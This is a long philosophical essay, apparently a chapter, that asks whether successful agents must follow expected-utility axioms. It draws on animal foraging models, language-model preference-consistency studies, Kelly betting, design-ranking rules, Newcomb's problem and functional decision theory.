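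The same is true of choice. The agent that considered each of its 98 bets separately satisfied every axiom of expected utility but achieved a fifth of what was possible, while the agent that violated continuity did as well as any agent could. The first agent was closer to the ideal if that means satisfying more of the axioms, but the second was closer if it means getting nearer to a perfect agent's result. If the result is the target, the axioms are useful only when following them helps to reach it.

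Steps toward ideal rationality often help. Chess programs generally play better when they look further ahead, as a perfect player would, although the computer scientist Dana Nau showed in the early 1980s that in some games a deeper search leads to worse moves. Small repairs, such as dropping a circular preference, are also worth making if the rest of the design doesn't depend on the fault. For a larger change, the builder has to compare how well the machine works before and after it.

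## Whether evolution and training produce coherent agents

Evolution and the training of AI systems both keep designs that work and discard those that don't. If agents had to be coherent to work, both processes should produce coherent agents. But a coherent agent would not prove that coherence was necessary, because the process may have found one good design among several. All birds have feathers, for example, but feathers aren't necessary for flight, since bats fly without them. A capable but incoherent agent is stronger evidence because it refutes the claim that no incoherent agent can work, although a coherent rival might still work better.

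### The argument from natural selection

Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, reconstructed the case for expecting evolution to make animals rational, partly from hints in Dennett's work. On this argument, true beliefs generally help an animal cope with its surroundings, so natural selection favours ways of reasoning that generally yield them. Such reasoning is rational, so natural selection favours rational reasoning, and psychologists who find people reasoning badly must be misreading their results.

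Psychologists have found much bad reasoning. In one experiment, students saw four half-covered cards and had to say which ones to uncover to check whether every card with a circle on its left half also had one on its right half. Only five of 128 got it right. Yet 22 of 24 people solved a puzzle that had the same logic but was about checking whether sealed envelopes had the right stamp.

Stich rejects both premises of the argument. Against the first, he cites the psychologist John Garcia, who gave rats food or water with a distinctive taste and then made them ill with radiation. The rats avoided that taste after a single episode. Other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. Stich suspects that most illnesses in wild rats have nothing to do with distinctive food, in which case the rats' rule is usually wrong. Selection could favour the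 rule anyway, because a rat loses little by avoiding wholesome food and may die if it eats poison.

This is a good objection to the claim that selection favours true beliefs, but not to expected utility. Suppose food causes one illness in ten, and a rat loses 1 unit of utility by avoiding a harmless food and 50 by eating a poisonous one again. Its expected loss is 0.9 if it avoids the food and 5 if it keeps eating it. A rat with perfectly accurate probabilities would therefore avoid the food too.

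Against the second premise, Stich describes a toad that learns from one bad experience not to eat a noxious kind of millipede, but will swallow airgun pellets that someone rolls past it until it is too full to jump. The toad's way of deciding what to eat generally works, but Stich doubts that applying it to pellets is rational. Houston, McNamara and Steer point out in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* that several rules may work well in the environment where an animal evolved, while some of them may work very badly in a new one, such as a laboratory. Evolution would not favour the rule that also copes with pellets, because toads did not evolve around them, just as a builder has no reason to prepare a machine for environments outside its specification.

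### Models in which selection favours a circle

The toad makes a mistake, but biologists have also built models in which an animal does as well as possible and still breaks the norms. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston showed in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that an animal which gains food at the highest possible rate can have circular preferences. One cause, according to the abstract, is that an option may soon disappear.

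A simple case, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose a bird always finds two foods at a time and needs six minutes to find each pair. There are three foods, and every pair of them is equally common:

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes before it is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Fruit | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Grub | 7 | 4 | 1 |

If the bird finds a beetle and a fruit, it should eat the beetle first. The fruit will still be there two minutes later, so the bird gets both, for 13 units. If it ate the fruit first, the beetle would escape. If it finds a fruit and a grub, it can have only one, and the fruit is worth more. If it finds a grub and a beetle, it can also have only one, and the grub is worth the extra two minutes. The bird therefore picks beetle over fruit, fruit over grub, and grub over beetle. It gains about 54 units an hour this way, while a bird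 that doesn't choose in a circle can gain at most 52.

An option can also affect an animal's choice when the animal doesn't take it. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) presents a model in which having another option can protect an animal against a run of bad luck. For example, a well-fed animal can risk trying an unreliable source of food if a reliable one will still be there when it gets hungry. Its current choice then depends on what else is available, and this can make its choices intransitive.

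The usual reply is that these choices are coherent once we describe the options properly. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* starts from the principle that an option's value depends on the chooser's state as well as on the option. Similarly, we can describe the bird as choosing between "beetle, then fruit" and "fruit only" rather than between a beetle and a fruit. If we score each of these options by the energy it yields, minus a penalty for the time it takes, the bird always picks the one with the higher score.

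This reply is correct, and it is stronger than the claim that every behaviour maximises some utility function, because the biologist fixes the measure of success before looking at the choices. But it changes what the norm requires, by applying transitivity to complete courses of action instead of foods. Anything that maximises a number assigned to courses of action has transitive preferences among them. A designer who built transitive preferences among foods into the bird would make it worse at feeding itself.

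The choices in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* are harder to redescribe. In this model, each animal chooses once in its life between two actions that lead to random numbers of offspring, and it has a fixed probability of choosing each. Suppose three years in four are dry. In a dry year, every nest in the valley produces three young and every nest on the hill produces none, and in a wet year the reverse happens. An animal that wants offspring should nest in the valley, where it has a 75 per cent chance of three young rather than 25 per cent. But if all its descendants do the same, the first wet year will wipe them out. A family grows fastest in the long run, by about 71 per cent a generation, if each member nests in the valley with a probability of three quarters and on the hill otherwise.

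The animals that nest on the hill accept a smaller chance of the same prize, which violates the independence axiom. Their behavior becomes coherent if we treat the whole family as the agent. The family then acts like the gambler who bets a fifth of their money each time, with the logarithm of its size as its utility. The individual animals remain incoherent, and natural selection does not favor correcting them.

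Selection may also favour a milder departure from independence. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* presents a model in which maximising fitness leads an animal to give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant. The paper links this weighting to the family of theories that includes Buchak's risk-weighted utility.

### What experimenters find in animals

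These models show what selection could favour, and experiments on real animals give mixed results. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) offered male flies pairs of females from ten inbred lines. The males' choices ranked all ten lines in a single order, and choosing this way brought them more offspring. The ranking is unlikely to be luck, since tossing a coin for each of the 45 pairs would produce a complete ranking only about once in ten million tries.

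The worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 nerve cells, can pass an even stricter test. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, experimenters varied the amounts as well as the kinds of food on offer and found that the worms chose as if they were maximising utility. Yet *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms of the same species preferred the first of three odours to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A group can show such a circle, as in a vote, when each member has a consistent ranking but the rankings differ. The experimenters ruled out this explanation.

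They had to adjust the doses to find a combination that reliably produced the circle. This fits the earlier conclusion that pressure towards coherence is strongest in situations an agent meets often. But there are many other known violations. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* mentions cases in starlings, hummingbirds, honeybees and even amoebas. All these organisms have survived for a very long time, so they don't need to be fully coherent about the things they choose between in order to survive.

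### Whether language models have consistent preferences

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, provide a second test, because their makers train them by repeatedly adjusting them to perform better. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked which outcome each model would prefer. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers asked most questions ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

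They then looked for utilities that would fit the answers. Since a model may answer the same question differently each time, they gave each outcome a range of utilities in the shape of a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The predicted chance of choosing x over y is

Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) ),

where Φ converts a number into the share of a standard bell curve that lies below it. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

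Preferences became more consistent as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a circle, whereas deciding each pair by coin toss would produce circles in a quarter of them. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices better. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the models followed expected utility by including lotteries among the options. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes, even when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

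Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated part of this result in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models, and the utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. But offering the models outcomes they preferred did not reliably make them work harder. A utility function can thus describe a model's answers very well without having much influence on what the model does.

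### What a forced choice hides

Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign of more complete preferences. But an agent with complete preferences can be indifferent between two options, and so answer indecisively. And an agent with gaps in its preferences, like Maya with her two jobs, would still have to answer A or B.

Models often decline to choose when they are allowed to. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their preferences in general terms and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". They gave these answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked a model about the value of lives in different countries. The model could rate the lives equally when a neutral answer was available, but appeared to rank them when it wasn't.

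Mazeika and colleagues allow for indifference. They found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, always answered A when choosing between $3,000 and a car, regardless of which was option A. It took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. They infer that always answering A is how the model expresses indifference, and they count such answers as an even split. Doing so makes the fitted utilities more accurate for many models. But a model with a gap in its preferences could answer the same way. A better test would raise the sum to $3,100. An indifferent model should then take the money, whereas a model with a gap might still answer A.

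Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the preferences more strictly. They rewrote each of 100 outcomes in seven versions, from least to most desirable, and had the models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model that prefers version 5 to version 4 should choose version 5 over any given alternative at least as often as it chooses version 4. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time. But on average only 59.5 per cent of their seven-step series were free of reversals.

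The test is strict, because one small dip spoils a whole series. If reversals were independent, a failure rate of about 8 per cent at each of the six steps would be enough to produce the result. So these findings are compatible with preferences that mostly point the right way, but they do count against the idea that greater capability removes the remaining faults. Among three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the middle one was the most consistent:

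| Model | Series without reversals | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |

Reasoning before answering helped all three more than moving from Mini to the full model did, though many reversals remained. This resembles Pollock's picture, in which reasoning corrects quick routines.

The faults also seem to be more than random slips. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a rule that holds if a model has a single ranking and noise affects every option equally. If the model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Every model broke the rule on every set of questions, by more than chance could explain. This may be because a model answers from several rankings.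 If it had the rankings of the three company directors whose votes formed a circle, and picked one at random each time, it would choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X two thirds of the time.

Unequal noise could also explain why a model breaks the rule. Suppose the value a model assigns to A varies widely from one question to the next, while B is always slightly better than C. The model will pick B over C every time but A over C only some of the time, even if A is best on average. Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows for this because it gives each outcome its own variance, so breaking the rule does not prove that the model lacks a single ranking.

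### Choices that the model has to carry out

In all these studies the models only stated their preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models act on their choices. Each model picked one of two questions and answered it, or picked one of two professional tasks and started work. For the questions, more capable models had circular preferences less often, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and their frequency.

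Some models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second, and this alone can produce circular preferences. When Wang and colleagues excluded these models, the correlation for questions weakened slightly to −0.60. For professional tasks it weakened to −0.25, which could easily be chance. They prefer to include the models because a circular preference is incoherent whatever its cause. That is a reasonable way to describe the models' behaviour, but the cause matters to a builder, who can deal with a bias towards the first option by asking each question twice, with the options swapped the second time.

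In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found a bias of this kind in all but one of the open-weight models they tested on investment choices. Most models did well on the axioms overall. They did worst on the requirement that adding a third option should not change the choice between the first two, which is one of the requirements that McNamara and colleagues' well-adapted animals also violate.

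Even if capability and coherence rise together, capability may not require coherence. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and they may pick up fairly consistent preferences from it. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that shared training data explains why the utilities of different large models become more alike. A circular preference about kayaks and parrots would probably not have hurt a model's performance in training.

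Comparing a model before and after its makers train it to be useful can help separate the two explanations. Ajayi and colleagues tested one model, GLM-4.5, at both stages. Without step-by-step reasoning, 10 per cent of series were free of reversals before this training and 80 per cent after it. The difference is probably exaggerated, because the researchers read the early version's exact probabilities, so even the smallest dip counted as a reversal. The finished models mostly chose the same option every time, and ties did not count against them.

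The evidence from language models therefore only weakly supports the claim that success requires coherence. It is stronger evidence against the strict version of that claim, since GPT-5.4 was among the most capable models of its time and still had many preference reversals. But these preferences were about imaginary outcomes, and a model could be inconsistent about those while pursuing its user's goal very consistently.

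### Whether capable models fail consistently

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at tasks with a definite goal, such as answering science questions and repairing software. They usually had a model attempt each task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the error in its average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Their measure of incoherence is

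variance / (bias² + variance).

A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. A model whose answers scatter around the right one scores 1.

The models' incoherence scores rose as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Model size had no consistent effect. In one family, larger models scored lower on easy questions but the same or higher on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently rather than steadily pursue the wrong goal.

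The measure is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the model's answers scatter less. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 10, and a large one has 4 and 6. The small model's incoherence is 25 per cent and the large one's is 60 per cent, although the large model has the lower variance. The blogger RobertM complains in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. In the discussion below that post, one of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". The measure does not test the norms of choice, since a model that made the same circular choices every time would have no variance.

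The link with long reasoning may also reflect the questions more than the models. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question, and the long ones still varied more. But *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that, whoever is reasoning, a long argument may make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can.

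A builder can reduce the variance by combining several attempts. Averaging 32 answers cuts it to about 1/32 of its original value but leaves the bias unchanged. This works for exam questions, but an agent that has already sold shares or sent an email usually cannot try again.

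## Whether judging designs already assumes expected utility

To compare designs, a builder needs a measure of how well each one does, and when results depend partly on luck, the usual measure is an average. In *The Phylogeny of Rationality*, Pollock specifies "probable success", and Russell and Subramanian use expected value. But the norm of expected utility also requires agents to weight results by their probabilities, so the design argument's first premise, its specification, may already assume what it is meant to prove.

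### The charge of circularity

Plan A, again, is worth 10 or 0 with equal chances, and plan B is worth 4 for certain. A builder who ranks designs by their average result will build a machine that chooses A, and one who ranks them by their worst result will build a machine that chooses B. Each machine follows the rule its builder used to select it. The first builder cannot cite the machine as evidence for averaging, because the second has equally good evidence for considering only the worst case.

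If computing power is unlimited, deriving expected utility from the design problem is circular. Russell and Subramanian define a perfectly rational agent as one whose responses have the highest expected value, so the best design maximises expected value by definition. Their standard for real machines, bounded optimality, has less predictable results. For example, it can favour the program whose three probabilities for a horse race added up to 0.9. But that program was best only because it had the smallest average error.

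Many other conclusions of the design argument don't assume expected utility. An agent without fast routines burns its hand on the stove, which is bad both on average and in the worst case. An agent that trades pizza slices in a cycle loses money whatever its builder's attitude to risk. The builder's standard settles in advance only how to weigh good results against bad ones when the outcome is uncertain.

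One could answer that this circularity is a useful test, since a good rule for choosing should at least recommend building agents that follow it. Expected utility and the worst-case rule both pass this test in the example.

### Success in the long run

A less circular measure of success would be how an agent ends up after many decisions. The old long-run defence of expected utility uses this measure and rests on the law of large numbers. As someone repeats the same gamble with independent results, the chance that their average result differs from the expected value by more than any given amount shrinks towards zero.

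Someone who keeps buying the 40p ticket that pays £1 on heads makes a profit if more than 40 per cent of the tosses are heads. Based on figures in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the chance of not making a profit is about 38 per cent after ten tosses, 3 per cent after 100, and less than one in a million after 1,000. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* extends the defence to a series of different decisions, provided that their results are independent, no single decision outweighs the rest, and earlier choices do not affect which decisions come later.

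A reader of that post objected that the law concerns averages, while an agent cares about its total. If someone bets £1 at even odds on a fair coin 10,000 times, their average result per bet will be close to zero, but their total will typically be about £100 above or below zero. The objection matters little when one option is better on average. Someone who buys 10,000 of the 40p tickets gains £1,000 on average, and the typical deviation from that is only £50.

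The conditions are a greater problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and that results are often connected. If one course of antibiotics fails, the next is more likely to fail too, because resistant bacteria may have spread. A builder is better placed than most people, since one design may run in thousands of machines. But machines that all face the same weather succeed or fail together, like the animals that nested in the valley.

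Even a long series of independent choices may be too short to make a risk-averse agent choose the option that is best on average. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson imagines a donor who can spend $50 either on curing one person of blindness for certain or on lobbying that has a 1 in 100 chance of saving 101 people's sight. Lobbying is slightly better, saving the sight of 1.01 people on average. A donor who dislikes risk may prefer the cure, but if she plans a long enough series of such donations as a whole, she should choose lobbying every time. The length required depends on her attitude to risk. If she follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², she would have to face the choice more than 320,000 times, or ten times a day for nearly 88 years. Wilkinson also shows that theories that allow for risk aversion can still recommend an option that is worse on average when the stakes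 are unusually high or the agent is near the end of its life.

### Staking everything

The gambler with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time shows that long-run success and the highest average can even conflict. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on such a coin at even odds.

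If a player stakes a share f of their money on heads, a win multiplies their wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. On average, each round multiplies it by

0.6(1 + f) + 0.4(1 − f) = 1 + 0.2f,

which is highest when f is 1. But a player who stakes everything is ruined by the first tail.

In a long game, about 60 per cent of the rounds will be wins, so the player's wealth will grow by a factor of about

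(1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4

a round. This is highest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2 and growth of about 2 per cent a round. The engineer John Kelly published the general rule in the 1950s: at even odds, stake the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

After 300 rounds, players who start with $25 and always stake the same share will have:

| Share staked | Average wealth | Median wealth |
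|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9,500 | $2,300 |
| 20% | $3.2 million | $10,500 |
| 40% | $266 billion | $12 |
| 100% | $14 trillion trillion | $0 |

Half of the players who stake 40 per cent end up with $12 or less. Their average is enormous only because a very few of them win extremely large sums.

*On Kelly Betting* (2017) notes that a player who maximises expected wealth must stake everything on any bet that gives them even a slight advantage. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) adds that this leads to ruin in the long run, however large the advantage, unless winning is certain. If a coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time, a player who bets everything on heads each round has about a one in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

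None of this contradicts the law of large numbers, because a player who has lost everything no longer faces the same gamble. If the player could stake only $1 a round and never ran out of money, the law would apply and betting every time would be the best policy.

### What logarithmic utility concedes

The usual reply is that utility is not the same as money. With the logarithm of wealth as utility, the expected gain from staking a share f is

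0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f),

which is highest at 20 per cent, so the successful gambler maximises expected utility after all.

This is correct, but the reply uses the logarithm because maximising its expected value leads to the policy that wins in the long run. According to *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023), maximising long-run growth always amounts to maximising expected utility, with a utility function that depends on how gains build up. Utility is the logarithm of money if gains multiply, and money itself if they add up, as with the $1 stakes. Two players who both want only to get rich would then have different utility functions if their gains built up differently. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) concludes that the logarithm in such cases "is not a utility at all". On that view, long-run growth is the real standard and expected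 utility is a convenient way to calculate it.

A defender of expected utility may say that utilities represent what an agent wants, whatever game it is playing. In that case, an agent that values every extra dollar equally should stake everything, accepting almost certain ruin for a tiny chance of a huge fortune. Perhaps that is rational for such an agent, but not because it is likely to end up rich. The long-run defence works only for utility functions that already suit the long run, while the norm is supposed to hold for all utility functions.

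### Agents with any goals whatever

In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, Schwarz asks whether one can defend the norm without assuming anything about what the agent wants. He thinks both parts of the usual defence, the axioms and the threat of sure loss, limit what the agent can care about.

The axioms require preferences among all lotteries over complete outcomes, including lotteries that yield one outcome for certain. But Machina's mother cares about fairness, so one of her outcomes is "Abigail gets the treat by a fair toss". No lottery can yield this outcome for certain, because if Abigail is certain to get the treat, the toss isn't fair. Money pumps have a similar problem, because they require the same outcome to be available at several points in a series of trades. If an agent cares which trades it has made, no outcome is available twice.

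Schwarz's tentative solution is to test rules on a simple agent that wants only money. If a rule leads this agent to lose money for nothing, it is a bad rule for getting money. If one rule must cover all agents, it is also a bad rule for everyone. Expected utility would pass the test, and he suggests it is the simplest general rule that does.

A builder has little reason to grant that assumption, since she could install one rule in a trading machine and another in a machine that shares out treats. The test is also easier to pass than it looks, because Schwarz assumes that the simple agent prefers more money to less, but not that each dollar is worth the same to it. An agent that stakes all its money on Haghani and Dewey's coin and one that stakes a fifth can both maximise expected utility, with different utility functions, so a builder cannot use the test to choose between them. A resolute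 agent that follows Buchak's theory would also avoid losing money for nothing.

### Other ways to rank designs

The simplest way to avoid the charge of circularity is to make success all or nothing. Haghani and Dewey capped their payments at $250. In their simulations, players who always staked 10, 15 or 20 per cent of their money had a 95 per cent chance of reaching the cap, while players who staked 5 or 40 per cent had about a 70 per cent chance. A builder who wants a machine that reaches $250 only has to assume that a 95 per cent chance of success is better than a 70 per cent chance, which nobody disputes.

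If this is what Pollock means by "probable success", his first premise is not circular. But most aims can be achieved to different degrees. To compare a certain $100 with an even chance of $250, the builder could ask what chance of $250 would be as good as $100, and then treat the two as interchangeable in every gamble. That procedure relies on continuity and independence, so judging designs by partial success again assumes the disputed axioms.

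Other standards do without probabilities. Suppose a builder has four designs for a harvesting machine. Here a design's regret is its gap from the best of the four on the same ground:

| Design | Dry ground | Wet ground | Average, if equally likely | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Tracks | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Half-track | 15 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
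| Old tracks | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

Wheels have the highest average if dry and wet ground are equally likely. Tracks have the best worst score. The half-track has the smallest maximum regret, so it is the choice under the minimax regret rule. The old tracks are dominated, since the new ones do better on both kinds of ground.

Each alternative to the average has drawbacks. A builder who looks only at the worst score will choose tracks even if the ground is wet only one day in a million. If the specification includes a flood in which every machine scores 0, all the designs have the same worst score and the builder cannot rank them this way. Under minimax regret, the choice can depend on designs that nobody would build. If an amphibious machine that scores 0 on dry ground and 18 on wet is added, the largest regrets become 18 for wheels, 15 for the half-track and 14 for tracks. The builder should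 then switch from the half-track to tracks, although the amphibious machine itself comes last with a regret of 20.

Rejecting dominated designs is the hardest standard to dispute, and it does not assume expected utility as long as each design has a definite score in each environment. It also rules out the fewest designs, only one of the four. When scores also depend on chance, Wald's theorem compares designs by their average scores, which again assumes expected utility. A builder could instead count one design as better only if, for every possible score, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that score. This comparison is consistent with both expected utility and Buchak's theory, so it favours neither. But it cannot rank a player who stakes 20 per cent against one who stakes 40 per cent, because the first has a better chance of a modest fortune and the second has a better chance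 of an enormous one.

### The designer's goals and the agent's

All these standards require someone to supply scores. For Russell and Subramanian, that is the designer. In one of their examples, the builders of a letter-sorting machine want accurate sorting, few rejected letters and no jams.

Pollock's specification uses the agent's own likings instead. Taken literally, it makes the builder's job too easy, because an agent that liked every situation would succeed without doing anything. So the builder has to decide what the agent will like before comparing designs, and will presumably do so with some further purpose in mind.

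An owner's goals can conflict with a machine's even when both want money. Suppose an owner gives $25 to each of 1,000 machines, and each bets on its own 60 per cent coin for ten rounds. If they all stake everything each time, most are soon ruined, but about six finish with $25,600. The owner ends up with about $155,000 on average, compared with $37,000 if every machine stakes a fifth of its money each round. Staking everything also has about a 98 per cent chance of producing the larger total. So an owner who wants the largest total has good reason to build machines that nearly all go bankrupt, while a machine that wanted to keep its own money would do better to stake a fifth. If all the machines had to bet on the same coin, the owner would be in the same position as a single machine.

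Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, argues that rationality is a property of the relationship between an agent and its designer. An agent with limited computing power is a program that runs at a certain speed, and it may not make choices in the decision-theoretic sense. The designer does choose, by picking that program from the ones available, and decision theory applies to this choice. To judge whether the designer chose well, someone outside has to treat the designer as an agent too, with limited time and background assumptions.

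If Tash is right, building agents won't remove the circularity, because whoever judges a design needs a standard, and judging that standard requires another. He also claims that neither an agent nor a designer can apply a notion of rationality to itself. This is less worrying than it sounds, since he allows that one part of an agent can judge another. Similarly, an engineer can judge last year's methods as an outsider would, though she will still rely on this year's assumptions.

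### Which environments count

A designer's assumptions include the probabilities of the different environments, and these can decide which design is best. In the harvesting example, wheels have the highest average score if the chance of dry ground is above 37.5 per cent, the half-track if it is between 25 and 37.5 per cent, and tracks if it is below 25 per cent. Two builders who agree about every score and both maximise expected value can therefore build different machines if they assign different probabilities. In natural selection, the probabilities in effect come from past environments, which is why toads swallow airgun pellets. A human builder has to estimate them from records and guesses.

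Some designs depend less on the guess. Russell and Subramanian construct programs that meet their weaker standard whatever the deadlines turn out to be, so a builder with faster hardware can use them without knowing the deadlines.

A builder can also depend less on the guess by having the machine check the ground itself. A harvester that could detect wet ground and swap its wheels for tracks would score 20 in the dry and 6 in the wet. It would have the highest average whatever the mix of dry and wet ground, its worst score would tie for the best, and it would have no regret, so a builder could choose it without first settling how to rank designs. But sensors and spare tracks add weight. If they lowered both scores by 1, the machine would still have the smallest regret, and the highest average if dry and wet ground were equally likely, but a builder who looked only at the worst score would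 choose plain tracks.

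## When the best design makes a choice that looks wrong

The best design by a builder's chosen standard may still make choices that look irrational at the time. This can happen when other agents treat the machine according to how they expect it to behave, because being disposed to act a certain way can then bring rewards that the acts themselves do not. In such cases, the best agent to build seems to be one that does not always choose the best act. Premise 4 of the design argument, that any feature shared by all workable designs is thereby a norm of rational choice, does not allow for this difference between the best agent and one that always chooses the best act.

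### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Nozick (1969) gave the first published account of Newcomb's problem. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor has already put the million in B if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and has left B empty if she predicted that it would take both. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use in *Functional Decision Theory*, she is right 99 per cent of the time. On average, agents then receive:

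- taking only B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- taking both: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

A builder whose machine will face this predictor should make it take only B. But by the time the machine chooses, the $1,000,000 is either in B or not. If p is the chance that it is, taking only B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

The norm of maximising expected utility doesn't settle the choice, because evidential and causal decision theory both satisfy it but weight outcomes by different probabilities. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act, so an agent that follows it takes only B. Causal decision theory uses the probability that the act would bring the outcome about, so an agent that follows it takes both.

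Each of the two theories does worse than the other in some cases, so we can't decide between them by asking which makes the richer machine. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. An agent that follows evidential decision theory and would enjoy smoking gives it up, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. The agent loses the pleasure and is no healthier for it.

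Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the two cases by imagining a follower of causal decision theory that can bind itself in advance. Before the predictor makes her prediction, it would commit to taking only B, since this would cause her to fill the box, but it would see no point in committing not to smoke. A builder also acts before the prediction, so a builder who accepts causal decision theory will build a machine that does not follow it. The two sides can agree about which agent to build and still disagree about which act is rational.

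### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take it to the city if it will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She can't make it pay, but she can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether it is lying. Dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. If the driver is equally accurate about honest and dishonest promises, the average losses are:

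- an agent that will pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- an agent that will not: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Once the agent is in the city, though, it gains nothing by paying. Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay, and because they can foresee this, they cannot honestly promise to. A builder who expected such drivers would therefore reject both designs.

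Many people think the agent should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the case has the same structure as a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see the million. Most people think the agent in that version should take the extra $1,000 as well. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that morality may explain the difference, since an agent that refuses to pay betrays someone who saved its life. If so, the intuition that the agent should pay is weak evidence about rational choice.

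### Taking the best design as the standard

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that the rational choice is the one that the best disposition leads to. He considered the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people both gain if both keep an agreement, but each does better by breaking it whatever the other does. People who always maximise their own utility will break such agreements, so others will often refuse to make agreements with them. Gauthier recommended "constrained maximization", which means keeping mutually beneficial agreements in these situations and maximising one's own utility in all others. Darwall (2022) explains that Gauthier then concluded that the theory it is rational to accept is also the correct theory of rational conduct. This step relies on something very like premise 4.

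Yudkowsky and Soares defend a similar view, which they call functional decision theory. The agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Two working calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 both show 7,336, however far apart they are. In the same way, an accurate predictor has already computed the agent's decision. So when the agent imagines taking both boxes, it also imagines that the predictor has left B empty, and it takes only B. It also pays the driver. But it smokes, because the lesion doesn't compute its decision.

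An agent of this kind is hard to blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000. Publication would also incriminate her, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. An agent that pays loses $1,000 every time. If she wrongly predicts payment in 0.09 per cent of cases, an agent that refuses loses $900 on average. An agent that follows functional decision theory therefore refuses, even after the program has started and refusing is certain to cost it $1,000,000. If her error rate were 0.11 per cent, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and the agent would pay.

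Yudkowsky and Soares ask which theory we would want a beloved daughter to follow. They think it would be strange if the correct theory didn't give its followers the best outcomes. They also expect that an agent following the correct theory would choose to keep following it. An agent that follows causal decision theory and can rewrite its own program would stop using the theory for future problems of this type. But their own theory is unfinished. An agent that follows it has to reason about what would happen if a function had an output that it logically cannot have, and they have no satisfactory account of how to do this.

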